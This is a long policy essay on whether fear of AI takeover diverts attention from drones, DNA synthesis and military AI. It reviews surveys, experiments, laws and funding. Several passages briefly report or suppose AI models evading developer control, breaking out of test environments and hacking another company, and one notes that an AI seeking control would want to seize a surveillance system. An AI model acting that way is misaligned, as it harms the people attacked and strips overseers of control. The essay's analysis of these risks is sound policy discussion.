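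Governments have discussed autonomous weapons at the UN for more than a decade. On 21 November 2026, a conference in Geneva agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The governments did not commit to binding rules. Brazil, Austria and five other countries had wanted to begin negotiating a rulebook, and about 100 countries supported binding rules. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to The News International's *'Killer robots'* (2026). The talks take place under a convention whose 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement.

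The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the outcome a "significant achievement". Max Tegmark, who founded the Future of Life Institute, complained that states had agreed "to just talk about the issue, for the 14th year". Both descriptions are fair, since the governments set a date for a possible accord but may never reach one. The main obstacle in Geneva was that some of the countries that make these weapons don't want to be restricted, and choosing better between device rules and AI rules wouldn't change that.

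The United States and China have spoken of human control in general terms. In September 2026, China's account of talks between Xi Jinping and Donald Trump included the phrase "always under human control" (Stan, *‘Always under human control’*, 2026). The two countries also agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). The presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, US treasury secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions made with AI.

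Bessent left the scope of the understanding unclear in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He first spoke of "any military decisions" and then said that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions". A rule about major actions might keep AI from starting a war, but it wouldn't cover one drone searching for gas tanks over Zaporizhzhia. It is also unclear whether a commander's hasty approval would count as involvement. Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how the understanding would work. If they do make it precise, it will be a rule about who or what controls the weapons, a question Lanier thought unimportant.

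### The price of controlling devices

Lanier said that dangerous devices would require a new societal structure, but did not describe it. Nick Bostrom, whose book on superintelligence had helped to start the 2014 argument, wrote the best-known account of what such a structure might involve. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares inventing to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial inventions) or grey (mixed ones). A black ball is an invention that by default destroys the civilisation that makes it. Bostrom's main example is an imaginary history in which nuclear weapons turned out to be easy enough for anyone to make at home.

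He calls the world's present arrangement the "semi-anarchic default condition". Governments have little ability to stop crimes before they happen, no authority can make all governments cooperate, and almost any act will appeal to a few of the world's billions of people. The hypothesis is that continued technological progress will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves this condition. The problem closely resembles Lanier's, though the drones in Lanier's story could kill a great many people without ending civilisation.

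A hypothetical example shows why Bostrom's remedies are so drastic. Suppose that a million people could each destroy a city and that one in 100,000 of them tries each year. That makes ten attempts a year. A control that stops 99% of them still leaves one destroyed city every ten years on average. It would have to stop 99.9% to reduce this to one a century. Ordinary policing never achieves rates close to these. Bostrom therefore describes a "high-tech panopticon", in which everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones, and software alerts officers to suspicious behaviour. He presents it as something a civilisation might need if it drew a black ball, not as something to build now, and he acknowledges that such powers could serve a tyrant.

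Bryan Caplan, an economist, had already argued against such powers in *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008), a chapter in a book that Bostrom co-edited. Caplan argued that better surveillance could help a totalitarian government last, and that a world government would make the danger worse because no free countries would remain to compete with it. Anyone who accepts this has to weigh a possible black ball against a possible permanent dictatorship, and nobody has a good estimate of either. Kapoor and Narayanan's worry about AI restrictions also applies here. New dangerous technologies will keep arriving, so the powers a government takes to deal with one are likely to become permanent and to grow. A panopticon run by software would also be worth seizing for any AI trying to take control.

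How intrusive device control has to be therefore depends on how much harm one missed attempt can do. If a missed attempt involves one small drone, a control that stops 80% of attempts is well worth having, and a government can tolerate the rest without watching everyone. If it causes an epidemic, 80% is far too low, and most ways to raise it intrude on people who have done nothing wrong. AI-level control may then be less intrusive. If safeguards on AI models kept half of the million people in the example from ever learning how to destroy a city, there would be five attempts a year instead of ten, and nobody would have to wear a camera. But those safeguards may include limits on open-weight models that millions of people use for harmless work.

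## Whether fear of AI takeover reduces public concern about other dangers

A law requiring every DNA supplier to screen orders, or a programme to train police to stop drones, needs voters and politicians who care about it. Lanier's claim 4 is that talk of AI takeover uses up their interest. Researchers have tested this idea, at least for the public's worries.

### What one concern can take from another

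Fear of AI takeover could crowd out other dangers in at least five areas: people's own concern, news coverage, law-making, money and experts' time. Some of these are more strictly limited than others. An engineer who spends a day on takeover scenarios can't spend that day on drone detectors, but it is less obvious that someone who starts to worry about one danger must worry less about another.

Even when total attention is fixed, a gain for one subject doesn't determine which other subject loses. If a newspaper that prints 100 stories a month increases its coverage of AI takeover from 5 stories to 15, the 10 stories it drops could be about any other subject.

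| | AI takeover | Dangerous devices | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 5 | 5 | 90 |
| After, if all other subjects shrink in proportion | 15 | 4.5 | 80.5 |
| After, if takeover replaces devices first | 15 | 0 | 85 |
| After, if interest spreads from takeover to devices | 15 | 8 | 77 |

If stories about AI takeover reduce coverage of every other subject in proportion, dangerous devices lose half a story a month, and most of the lost coverage is of sport, crime and politics. Claim 4 is a serious complaint only if editors make takeover and dangerous devices compete for the same space. They might, if they run only one frightening technology story a month. But because the two subjects are similar, readers who follow one could also become interested in the other.

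The coronavirus pandemic let researchers see which of these limits are real, because a large new fear arrived almost everywhere within weeks. *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry* (Sisco, Constantino and colleagues, 2023) tracked attention and worry in the United States, Italy and China. As people became more worried about COVID-19 and paid more attention to it, they paid less attention to climate change but did not worry less about it. A conference poster on the same project, *A Finite Pool of Worry or a Finite Pool of Attention?* (Sisco, Constantino and colleagues, 2020), reported the same pattern for terrorism, which is closer to Lanier's subject.

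Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19*, surveyed the same 1,858 UK residents in April 2019 and June 2020. They found little evidence that concern about climate change had fallen, although the share of British tweets containing the word "climate" had dropped by more than half. However, *Finite pool of worry and emotions in climate change tweets* (2025) reports that people expressed less fear and anxiety in tweets about the climate when COVID-19 was surging, though this effect was strongest in 2020 and had weakened by 2022. *Climate Anxiety in Perspective*, a paper on young people's mental health, calls the evidence for a limited pool of worry mixed.

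These results make claim 4 more plausible for attention than for worry. The effect of AI warnings is probably no larger than the pandemic's, since the pandemic changed nearly everyone's daily life and warnings about AI have not.

### The complaint in 2023

In the spring of 2023, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton left Google and warned that AI could learn to destroy humanity. Soon after, the Center for AI Safety published a statement, signed by many leading researchers and executives, that compared the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war. In the Fast Company interview *Researcher Meredith Whittaker says AI’s biggest risk isn’t ‘consciousness’*, Whittaker, the president of the Signal Foundation, said Hinton's warnings were "distracting us from what's real on the ground", especially from the few corporations that control the technology. A month later she told the news site Context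 that privacy laws and labour organising offered the best chance of dealing with AI's main threats.

Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023), of the Oxford Internet Institute, urged people to recognise "when sci-fi is dressed up as science" and to focus on present problems. Price (2024) reports in *Big bang, low bar* that the editors of *Nature* told people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" and compared the warnings to a magician's sleight of hand.

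Lanier had made the same kind of complaint, but he was concerned about devices that kill, while the critics of 2023 mostly meant biased software, the treatment of workers and the loss of privacy. Whittaker had helped to organise Google's staff against a Pentagon contract to build vision software for military drones, but her complaint in 2023 was about corporate power over AI, which is a different problem from teenagers with printed drones.

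This difference affects how well the later evidence tests Lanier's argument. Bias and takeover are both problems with AI, so alarm about one could easily spread to the other. A drone with a human pilot or a mail-order pathogen need not involve AI, so evidence that fear of takeover doesn't reduce concern about bias may not apply to concern about drones or pathogens.

Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues came closest to Lanier's version in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, an essay in *Noema*. They thought that making the risk of extinction from AI a global priority would probably distract people from nuclear war, pandemics, climate change and military misuse of AI. Their reasons were that governments pass a limited number of laws each year, researchers can study only so much, and people take cues from one another about what deserves attention. They noted that society spends little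 on deflecting asteroids because other problems are more pressing.

The point about cues is the strongest part of the explanation by Richards and colleagues. Limited attention alone would leave slightly less for every other subject, but if people copy one another, they may all discuss one danger and stop discussing a similar one. The researchers offered no measurements showing that this was happening. They also conceded that talk of a rogue superintelligence could be useful because it draws policymakers to AI safety in general.

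Huw Price, a philosopher at Cambridge, objects that critics who dismiss warnings of AI takeover have not shown that the danger is small enough to ignore. He argues that the worse a possible disaster would be, the less likely it has to be before people can safely ignore it. If takeover is a real danger, time spent on it may be worthwhile even if other dangers get less attention. But an engineered epidemic could also be an enormous disaster, so this principle doesn't settle how to divide attention between the two. Price wants the same community of experts to consider short-term and long-term risks together.

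### The argument step by step

Swoboda and colleagues, who reconstructed the arguments from human frailty and from checkpoints, did the same for what they call the Distraction Argument. By existential risk they mean the risk of human extinction. The argument runs as follows:

1. Talk of existential risk from AI has four effects. It increases hype and investment, it lets technology executives dominate policy discussions while they argue for regulating themselves, it lets AI companies direct public discussion towards future risks, and it leads politicians to write proposals about future AI.
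2. If it has these effects, it distracts from the real harms that AI causes today.
3. So it distracts from those harms.

Swoboda and colleagues accept that funding for generative AI grew nearly eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but they think a simpler explanation is that ChatGPT attracted the money and also made people more afraid. Executives were prominent in policy debates long before anyone talked about extinction by AI, and those in industries such as tobacco and energy usually played dangers down. Swoboda and colleagues also find little sign that companies or politicians have turned away from present harms.

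They object to the second premise, arguing that attention and money are not always zero-sum. More investment in AI could fund work on both present and future harms, and a rule against a present harm may also reduce a future one. They concede that some trade-offs can occur. Someone worried about bias might fund the cleanup of training data, which someone worried about extinction might consider ineffective.

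Most of these objections show only that the argument is unproved. ChatGPT plausibly caused both the investment and the fear, but Swoboda and colleagues don't test this. The conclusion could be true even if none of the four effects were real. All four concern investors, companies or politicians, but the process that Richards and colleagues describe could also work directly on the public, as people notice what others are worried about. Testing that requires measuring the public's interest or concern.

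### Searches, followers and grants

Swoboda and colleagues rely partly on a 2023 analysis by Erich Grunewald, which examined whether that spring's warnings about AI had reduced interest in the harms it was already causing. Grunewald worked in AI governance and said he was closer to the camp that worries about extinction. He complained that people on both sides had made confident claims without checking them.

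Grunewald found little sign that fear of AI takeover had reduced concern about other dangers. The US government's executive order on AI in October 2023 dealt with bias, privacy and lost jobs as well as catastrophic risks. Prominent critics of present-day AI gained Twitter followers at least as quickly as before, and foundations continued to make large grants to their organisations. The British government's AI Safety Summit was an exception, since three of its four discussions of risk were on subjects related to extinction. Grunewald thought this was weaker evidence than the executive order, because an international summit naturally concentrates on global risks.

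He also used Google search data from January 2022 on to estimate how interest in existential risk affected interest in other subjects, allowing for interest in AI generally. He measured changes in standard deviations, a unit based on how much interest in each subject normally varies. When interest in existential risk was one standard deviation higher, interest in copyright was about 0.3 lower, and interest in the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased software, was about 0.3 higher. Most of the other effects were indistinguishable from zero. A change of 0.3 is fairly small. It would move a subject from the 50th percentile of its usual range to about the 62nd. The copyright result is also hard to interpret, because people search for copyright for many reasons unrelated to AI.

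These estimates are reliable only if nothing besides general interest in AI drives both kinds of search. A televised hearing covering both extinction and biased software could break that assumption by leading viewers to look up both. Grunewald said his model was not accurate and the evidence was weak.

One of his search terms was "lethal autonomous weapons", and interest in it rose after the spring of 2023. This is his measurement closest to Lanier's concern, and it counts slightly against claim 4. But some people may have searched for such weapons because they feared a takeover, and searching for a subject doesn't mean someone supports rules on it.

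### Three experiments with headlines

An experiment avoids the problem of hidden causes because researchers randomly assign what each participant reads. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reported three online experiments with 10,800 different people. The first ran in February 2024 with 3,000 Americans, the second in May with 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third in June with 4,800 Americans.

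In each experiment, one group read five headlines with short opening texts about AI as a threat to humanity. A second group read about AI's immediate harms, a third read about its benefits, and a control group read no headlines. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real news items in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in writing would not affect the results. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how large their impact would be.

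Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance. With that many tests at the usual 5% level, about three would appear significant by chance if the headlines had no effect, so the researchers corrected for the number of tests. The table shows how the headlines about existential risk changed average ratings.

| Rating | Study | Scale | Change | Significant after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
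| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | Yes |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | Yes |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | No |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harms | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | Yes |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | No |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | No |
| Likelihood of immediate harms | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | No |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | No |
| Impact of immediate harms | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | No, but very nearly |
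| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | No |

The headlines made people think AI more capable of causing a catastrophe, so participants did take in what they read. If concern about catastrophe had reduced concern about immediate harms, the ratings of those harms should have fallen, but only one did. In the second study, people who had read about existential risk expected immediate harms to have less impact, with a corrected p-value of 0.051, just above the usual cut-off of 0.05.

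That result deserves more attention than the paper's title suggests, but the larger third study didn't reproduce it. The third study's p-value implies a 95% confidence interval of about −0.2 to +0.4 for its estimate, which excludes a fall as large as 0.42. The simple average of the two estimates is about −0.15 on a ten-point scale. A large distraction is therefore unlikely, though a slight one is still possible.

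In the third study, participants in every group also thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and that immediate harms were more likely. They rated the impact of both about equally, which is surprising because existential harms could include the end of humanity. In *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, a University of Zurich press release about the study, Hoes says that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems. That is a fair summary of the result, and it leaves open the possibility that such discussion sometimes does.

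When the paper appeared, Arvind Narayanan said publicly that he had been wrong about the distraction argument and had changed his mind more than a year earlier. He is a leading defender of claim 3, so people can evidently accept claim 3 without claim 4.

Participants in the experiments came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Hoes and Gilardi balanced the samples for ideology and gender but did not sample randomly from either country. Participants also read five headlines once, which is very different from hearing about AI and extinction for three years.

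Participants who rate each danger separately also don't have to choose between them. Suppose a woman rates her concern about bias at 8 and about takeover at 5, then reads the headlines and rates them at 8 and 9. She is as worried about bias as before, but if she has time to write only one letter to her representative, she may now write about takeover. The earlier studies also asked participants to rank the outcomes, and the second of them measured support for AI policies, but the published article concentrates on the ratings.

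It also lists "importance of other societal issues" among the 19 outcomes that Hoes and Gilardi measured, but gives no result for it. This outcome is probably the most relevant to Lanier, because drones and pathogens are dangerous whether or not anyone uses AI.

### What people choose when they have to

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) made 1,063 Americans choose between messages about AI. The test, run in October 2025, used 18 messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each person answered 15 questions, picking the most and least compelling of four messages each time. A typical participant therefore saw each message about three times.

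Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Messages about weapons of mass destruction had modest appeal, mainly among Trump voters and the oldest participants. Existential risk came last overall and was the worst or second-worst theme for most groups. Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that people avoid reminders of death and have trouble caring about a danger with no connection to their own lives.

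If people find warnings about extinction less compelling than warnings about weapons, the extinction warnings probably aren't drawing much of the public away from concern about weapons. However, the test compares the appeal of messages and doesn't show whether hearing one weakens another. It also ranked the themes, so one had to come last, and different wording might have changed the order. Several members of the team work for organisations that campaign or advise on AI policy, and the team wanted to find messages that would get people to act.

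In June 2025 the same project surveyed about 2,000 people in each of five countries. Respondents ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment as a problem. Yet in various polls around 60% of people say they are concerned about losing control of AI. Many people evidently say they are worried about AI but don't give it much priority, so the worry is unlikely to reduce their concern about other dangers.

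Fear of AI is much stronger among people who go to hear about it. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed the audience of a talk at Harvard that March about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. After the talk, the 89 people who had answered questionnaires both before and after it gave a median probability of 70% that unimpeded AI development would lead to extinction or a severe loss of human power, and 96% agreed that reducing the risk should be a global priority. An audience for such a book is not typical of the public. The survey also asked only about AI, so it doesn't show whether the audience became more or less worried about pandemics.

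Experts seem to have remained concerned about weapons despite the debate over AI takeover. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 international experts chose the three of 24 kinds of AI risk that concerned them most for the years to 2030. They chose weapons and cyberattacks most often, at 26.8%, about twice the 12.5% expected by chance. Dangerous capabilities, a category closer to the fear of takeover, received 21.6%. But the list covered only AI risks, so it excluded dangers such as a drone swarm run entirely by people. A one-time survey also can't show what the experts would have chosen without the debate over takeover.

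### What nobody has measured

None of these experiments and surveys tested whether talk of AI takeover changes concern about drones or pathogens, and no newer study appears to have done so.

Researchers could run a better experiment fairly simply by sending one group regular news about AI takeover for two months and another group news about something unrelated. They would then ask everyone to divide 100 points among safeguards on AI, defence against drones, screening of DNA orders and a cause with no connection to technology, such as road safety. Because the total is fixed, any extra points the takeover group gave to AI would have to come from the other causes. If drones and DNA lost a larger share of their points than road safety did, that would support Lanier. If they lost the same share, talk of takeover would be drawing concern from other causes in general, not from his subject in particular.

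Such an experiment would still reveal little about institutions. *Did the COVID-19 Pandemic Reduce Attention to Environmental Issues?* describes research suggesting that political systems, like citizens, can give priority to only a few issues at once. A member of Congress who worries equally about AI and drones may have time to promote only one bill. Trippenbach and colleagues also point out that elites and institutions largely determine policy on issues the public gives low priority. AI could therefore crowd out other dangers in a few dozen offices without the change appearing in any survey of the public.

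## What laws, money and company conduct show about diversion

Lawmakers, funders and companies leave better records than the public does. Legislatures publish their bills, foundations report their grants, and companies that want regulation usually have to put their proposals in writing. If talk of AI takeover has distracted any of them from controlling dangerous devices, these records should contain some evidence of it.

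### Weapons in the AI laws

If fear of takeover had pushed physical dangers out of lawmakers' minds, the laws it inspired would deal with rogue machines and leave out weapons. California's SB 53, enacted in 2025, is a good test because several later laws and bills borrow from it. It covers frontier models, meaning general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The legal database CounselStack reproduces the definition of a catastrophic risk: a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must do one of three things:

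1. give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
2. carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
3. evade the control of its developer or user.

California's legislators therefore put loss of control on the same short list as pathogens and murder. But their definition gives an odd result when applied to Lanier's drones.

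| What a frontier model might foreseeably do | Catastrophic risk under SB 53? |
|---|---|
| Direct drones that kill 60 people in one attack, with nobody supervising it | Yes |
| Help teenagers plan an attack in which they direct the drones and kill 60 people | Probably not |
| Give terrorists expert help with a biological weapon that kills 60 people | Yes |
| Direct drones, unsupervised, that kill two people a day for a month | Doubtful, because the deaths may not be a single incident |
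| Choose targets for federal forces acting lawfully | No, because the definition excludes lawful federal activity |

The definition covers a swarm directed by an AI but mostly leaves out one directed by people. That is reasonable in a law about AI, since the teenagers would be guilty of murder anyway. But it makes coverage depend on who controls the swarm, which is the opposite of claim 1. The definition also excludes a drone's autopilot, because a frontier model must be designed for general use.

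SB 53 mostly requires large developers to publish how they assess and reduce these risks, to report serious incidents and to protect whistleblowers. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, objects that transparency is not enough. A company can name biological weapons in a document without doing much to prevent them, although the law does hold it to its own commitments.

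New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, uses the same definition of catastrophic risk, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. In the EU, AI developers can follow a code of practice to show that they comply with the AI Act. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that developers who follow the code must always assess four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; offensive cyber capabilities; and harmful manipulation. They are also expected to look for other risks to public health, safety and fundamental rights.

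The US government took up the subject later. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes a June 2026 executive order that called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to the most capable models up to 30 days before their release. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, dates the administration's change of position to April, when Anthropic announced its Mythos model. Officials had spent the previous months dismissing concerns about AI and national security. They were impressed by a model's ability to attack computers, which is dangerous whether a person or the model decides to use it.

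Three bills in Congress go further. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*). Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act is the mildest and sets no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside the companies and let officials limit how fast a developer's models gain capabilities. Hashim considers it the strongest of the three, but most of its measures would take 18 months to take effect.

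The FRONTIER Act follows California closely. *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026), a summary of the July version, lists the same three kinds of conduct and adds cyber weapons to the first. The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against other people, which is close to the human responsibility Lanier demanded in his debate with Goertzel.

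So legislators who target catastrophic AI do consider physical harm, but they try to prevent it by regulating AI models. None of these definitions gives a new duty to anyone who sells drones, printers or DNA, and fear of AI could still have slowed work on controlling those products.

### Progress on drones and DNA

Laws on frontier AI and laws on the means of physical harm have advanced in the same years. In 2025, California enacted SB 53, and Congress funded defence against drones and let more police disable them. In November 2026, while the frontier-AI bills were circulating, the White House issued its policy on screening synthetic DNA. The Jerusalem Post's headline described the policy as a defence "against potential AI threats", so alarm about AI may have helped get it adopted.

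The dates don't fit the explanation that the DNA policy was fifteen months late because officials were preoccupied with AI. The deadline passed in August 2025, and by Bullock's account the administration was still dismissing AI dangers until April 2026. More than half of the delay therefore came before the supposed distraction, and the policy appeared once officials were taking AI seriously.

Timing can rule out an explanation, because a cause can't come after its effect, but it can't prove one. Suppose Congress passes two drone laws in a quiet year and three in a year full of stories about AI takeover. The stories may still have prevented two laws if a drone attack in the second year would otherwise have led to five. A fall from three laws to one would be just as hard to interpret, since an election or a budget crisis could have caused it.

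Real events also prompt stories about AI catastrophe. *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reported in July on a bill to let the government shut down or restrict dangerous models, which followed the OpenAI model's attack on another company. The sponsors of the SAFE AI Act gave similar reasons. Representative Sara Jacobs complained that "the companies write their own rules" while their models break out of test environments and hack other firms (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). A legislator who dropped a drone bill that summer to work on AI might have been responding to a real event rather than a myth.

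Congress has limited time. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported in mid-September that none of the eleven had reached the House floor. They can't have taken floor time from bills on drones or DNA, though they may have taken committee time. Congress was also considering other AI subjects. Tech Policy Press' *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* records that a House subcommittee advanced more than a dozen bills on online harms to children, some about chatbots.

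In a hearing paper, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection contrasts the "concrete, common risks" of software that makes decisions about people with the "speculative and remote" risks of frontier models, whose consequences might be catastrophic. The committee asks how the legislature should weigh them. Both are risks from AI, so the comparison doesn't include a drone with a human pilot. Diversion might happen this way without anyone deciding on it, because a hearing about AI excludes dangers that don't need AI.

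AI oversight and DNA screening are most likely to compete for money at NIST, which must verify DNA screening programs. NIST also houses CAISI, the government's centre for evaluating AI models, which would gain large new powers over AI companies under the SAFE AI Act. Drew Endy already doubts that NIST will have the money for its DNA work. If Congress gives NIST both jobs but funds only one, concern about AI could crowd out DNA screening, though having both jobs in one institute might improve each if Congress funds them both.

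To find out whether diversion is happening, researchers would need records from legislators' offices showing how many staff hours go to AI takeover, drones and DNA, which hearings members attend, which bills they sponsor and how they vote. They could then compare offices that took on AI work after a surge of takeover coverage with similar offices that didn't. If the first group's monthly hours on drones and DNA fell from 20 to 14 while the second group's fell from 20 to 18, two of the first group's six lost hours would probably have been lost anyway, and the other four would be the estimated effect of taking on AI work. The surge should come from something like a bestselling book. The OpenAI incident would be a poor choice because it gave everyone a new reason to work on AI.

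### Where the money goes

*Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (Loi, Müller and Spielkamp, 2025), a position paper by the European advocacy group AlgorithmWatch, argues that fear of superintelligence redirects both funding and attention. It reports that Open Philanthropy, a large American foundation, has directed $336 million to AI safety research. That figure comes from a count published on the forum LessWrong in 2023, so it is out of date, and it doesn't show what the money would otherwise have paid for.

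Open Philanthropy has also funded work against pandemics for years, including a $16 million grant to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security in 2017. One grant can't be compared with a whole field's funding, but it shows that a leading funder of work on AI takeover treats engineered disease as part of the same work. Governments spend far more. The $500 million that Congress gave to drone defence in 2025 is about one and a half times everything Open Philanthropy had given to AI safety by the 2023 count. The $5 million a year proposed for NIST's DNA standards looks more like a sign of neglect than of competition from AI, since Congress could find that much without taking money from anything else.

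Loi and colleagues say that they take long-term risks seriously, but they object to longtermism, the view that effects on the far future should dominate decisions made now. Longtermist reasoning multiplies the size of a loss by its probability. If a trillion people might live in the future provided humanity survives, then lowering the chance of extinction by one in a million is worth a million lives on average, more than a drone defence that would certainly save a thousand. Loi and colleagues object that the probabilities are guesses and that the method can override the rights of anyone alive today. They concede that work on near and distant harms could in principle be complementary, but they think it stops being so once one side treats extinction as a different order of problem.

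The objection is serious, but it applies to some of Lanier's dangers more than others. An engineered pathogen that might end civilisation can rank as high as a superintelligent AI in this calculation, while a drone swarm that kills some hundreds of people can't. A funder who reasoned strictly in this way would therefore have grounds to neglect drones but not DNA screening, which makes diversion more plausible for drones. Such funders may not have paid for drone defence even if they had never heard of AI takeover, however, because armies and police forces have much more obvious reasons to do so.

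Loi and colleagues also worry about influence. Open Philanthropy's fellowship programme placed Max Katz in the office of Senator Martin Heinrich in 2022, and Heinrich became one of four senators leading the Senate's work on AI policy. Loi and colleagues call this direct institutional influence. It is at least evidence of access, but it would count as diversion only if the office had also dropped something else, and they don't suggest that it did.

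### Military targeting and *Mind the Gap*

The most detailed case for diversion concerns war. In *Mind the Gap*, Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker (2024) argue that policymakers focus so much on whether AI could help someone build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons that they overlook how armies already use it for surveillance and for finding targets. The paper's main examples are Gospel, Lavender and Where's Daddy, three Israeli systems that rely on personal data and that, according to Khlaaf and colleagues, facilitated a significant civilian death toll in Gaza. They add that defence contractors now offer language models for similar work, such as writing reports on possible targets from public sources.

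Khlaaf and colleagues argue that limited attention is only part of the explanation, because rules designed for one danger miss others. People who fear that a very capable model will help to build a weapon want rules that identify such models and keep them from spreading, so they settle on thresholds of computing power and limits on releasing a model's files. President Biden's 2023 executive order set its main reporting threshold at 10²⁶ operations. Almost no model had reached that level when Khlaaf and colleagues wrote, so the threshold didn't cover models that armies were already using. Neither kind of rule addresses the personal data in a model's training material, which could help an enemy to identify people and attack them.

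Later laws support part of this. SB 53 has the same threshold and, like the July version of the FRONTIER Act, excludes lawful federal activity. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) shows that New York's law does too. If the US military lawfully used a frontier model to choose targets, that use would fall outside all three definitions.

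But lawmakers would probably have exempted the armed forces even if nobody had mentioned biological weapons. A US state has little power over lawful federal operations, and Congress usually deals with the military in separate defence bills. The 2026 bill contained provisions on how the military and intelligence agencies assess and use AI, according to Tech Policy Press. Governments have still resisted binding rules at the Geneva talks, which deal only with autonomous weapons. Khlaaf and colleagues don't measure how much attention military targeting received before the debate about hypothetical weapons began, so they can't show that the debate reduced it. They also acknowledge that the three Israeli systems aren't foundation models, the general-purpose kind that the disputed rules cover, so even better rules on foundation models wouldn't have applied to them.

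The word "hypothetical" also fits less well now. Concern about such weapons is easier to justify than it was in 2024 because of the trial in which AI helped novices with hard biology questions.

*Mind the Gap* only partly supports Lanier. Khlaaf and colleagues blame talk about weapons, not takeover, and a pathogen is an actuator in Lanier's sense. If they are right, worry about one physical danger has drawn attention away from another. Their remedies include keeping personal data out of the training of commercial models and separating those models from military systems. These are rules about AI, so the paper doesn't support claim 3 either. It does give a plausible account of how a debate about the wrong danger can lead to laws that are badly scoped.

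### Who gains from the fear

Claim 5 is that people talk about AI takeover to avoid a political choice. Many other critics accuse AI companies of profiting from the fear, which makes their products sound powerful and may bring rules that suit them. We would expect people who want to avoid politics to describe the danger and propose nothing, but companies that profit from fear to make plenty of proposals, all of which benefit them.

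Loi and colleagues make both charges. They argue that agreement that extinction would be bad lets people look for technical solutions and skip "the harder task of democratic legitimation". This argument is the nearest modern equivalent of claim 5. They also observe that extinction is a comfortable risk for a company to discuss, because its profits are safe if AI stays under control and would no longer matter to anyone if it didn't.

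In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed laws that would require risk assessments and outside testing, put evaluators inside AI companies and let the government block dangerous training. Developers might also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. These proposals are hard to call avoidance, because deciding who may train an AI, and who may stop them, is a political choice of the kind Lanier said the technology world wouldn't face. But the choice is about AI, not drones, so a determined defender of claim 5 could say that Amodei is still avoiding the harder choice.

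That defence works better for politicians than for technologists. The heaviest duties in SB 53 fall on the handful of developers with annual revenues above $500 million, while a background check on drone buyers would inconvenience many voters. If legislators find it easier to confront a few rich companies than their own constituents, they have a motive, unrelated to mythology, to prefer AI-level control. Nobody seems to have tested this, but Congress's generosity to drone defence, which places no burden on drone owners, is what one would expect if it were true.

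The charge that companies profit has more evidence. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry has turned regulation to its own advantage, often by making compliance too expensive for newcomers, according to the Axios article *AI leaders beg* (2026). Anthropic's earlier lobbying gives the accusation some support. In October the company confirmed that it had shown lawmakers a draft bill, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). The draft would override some state laws. It would let the government block a model only if it posed an imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, through a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. AI companies could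 pay their own evaluators, provided the payment didn't depend on the results.

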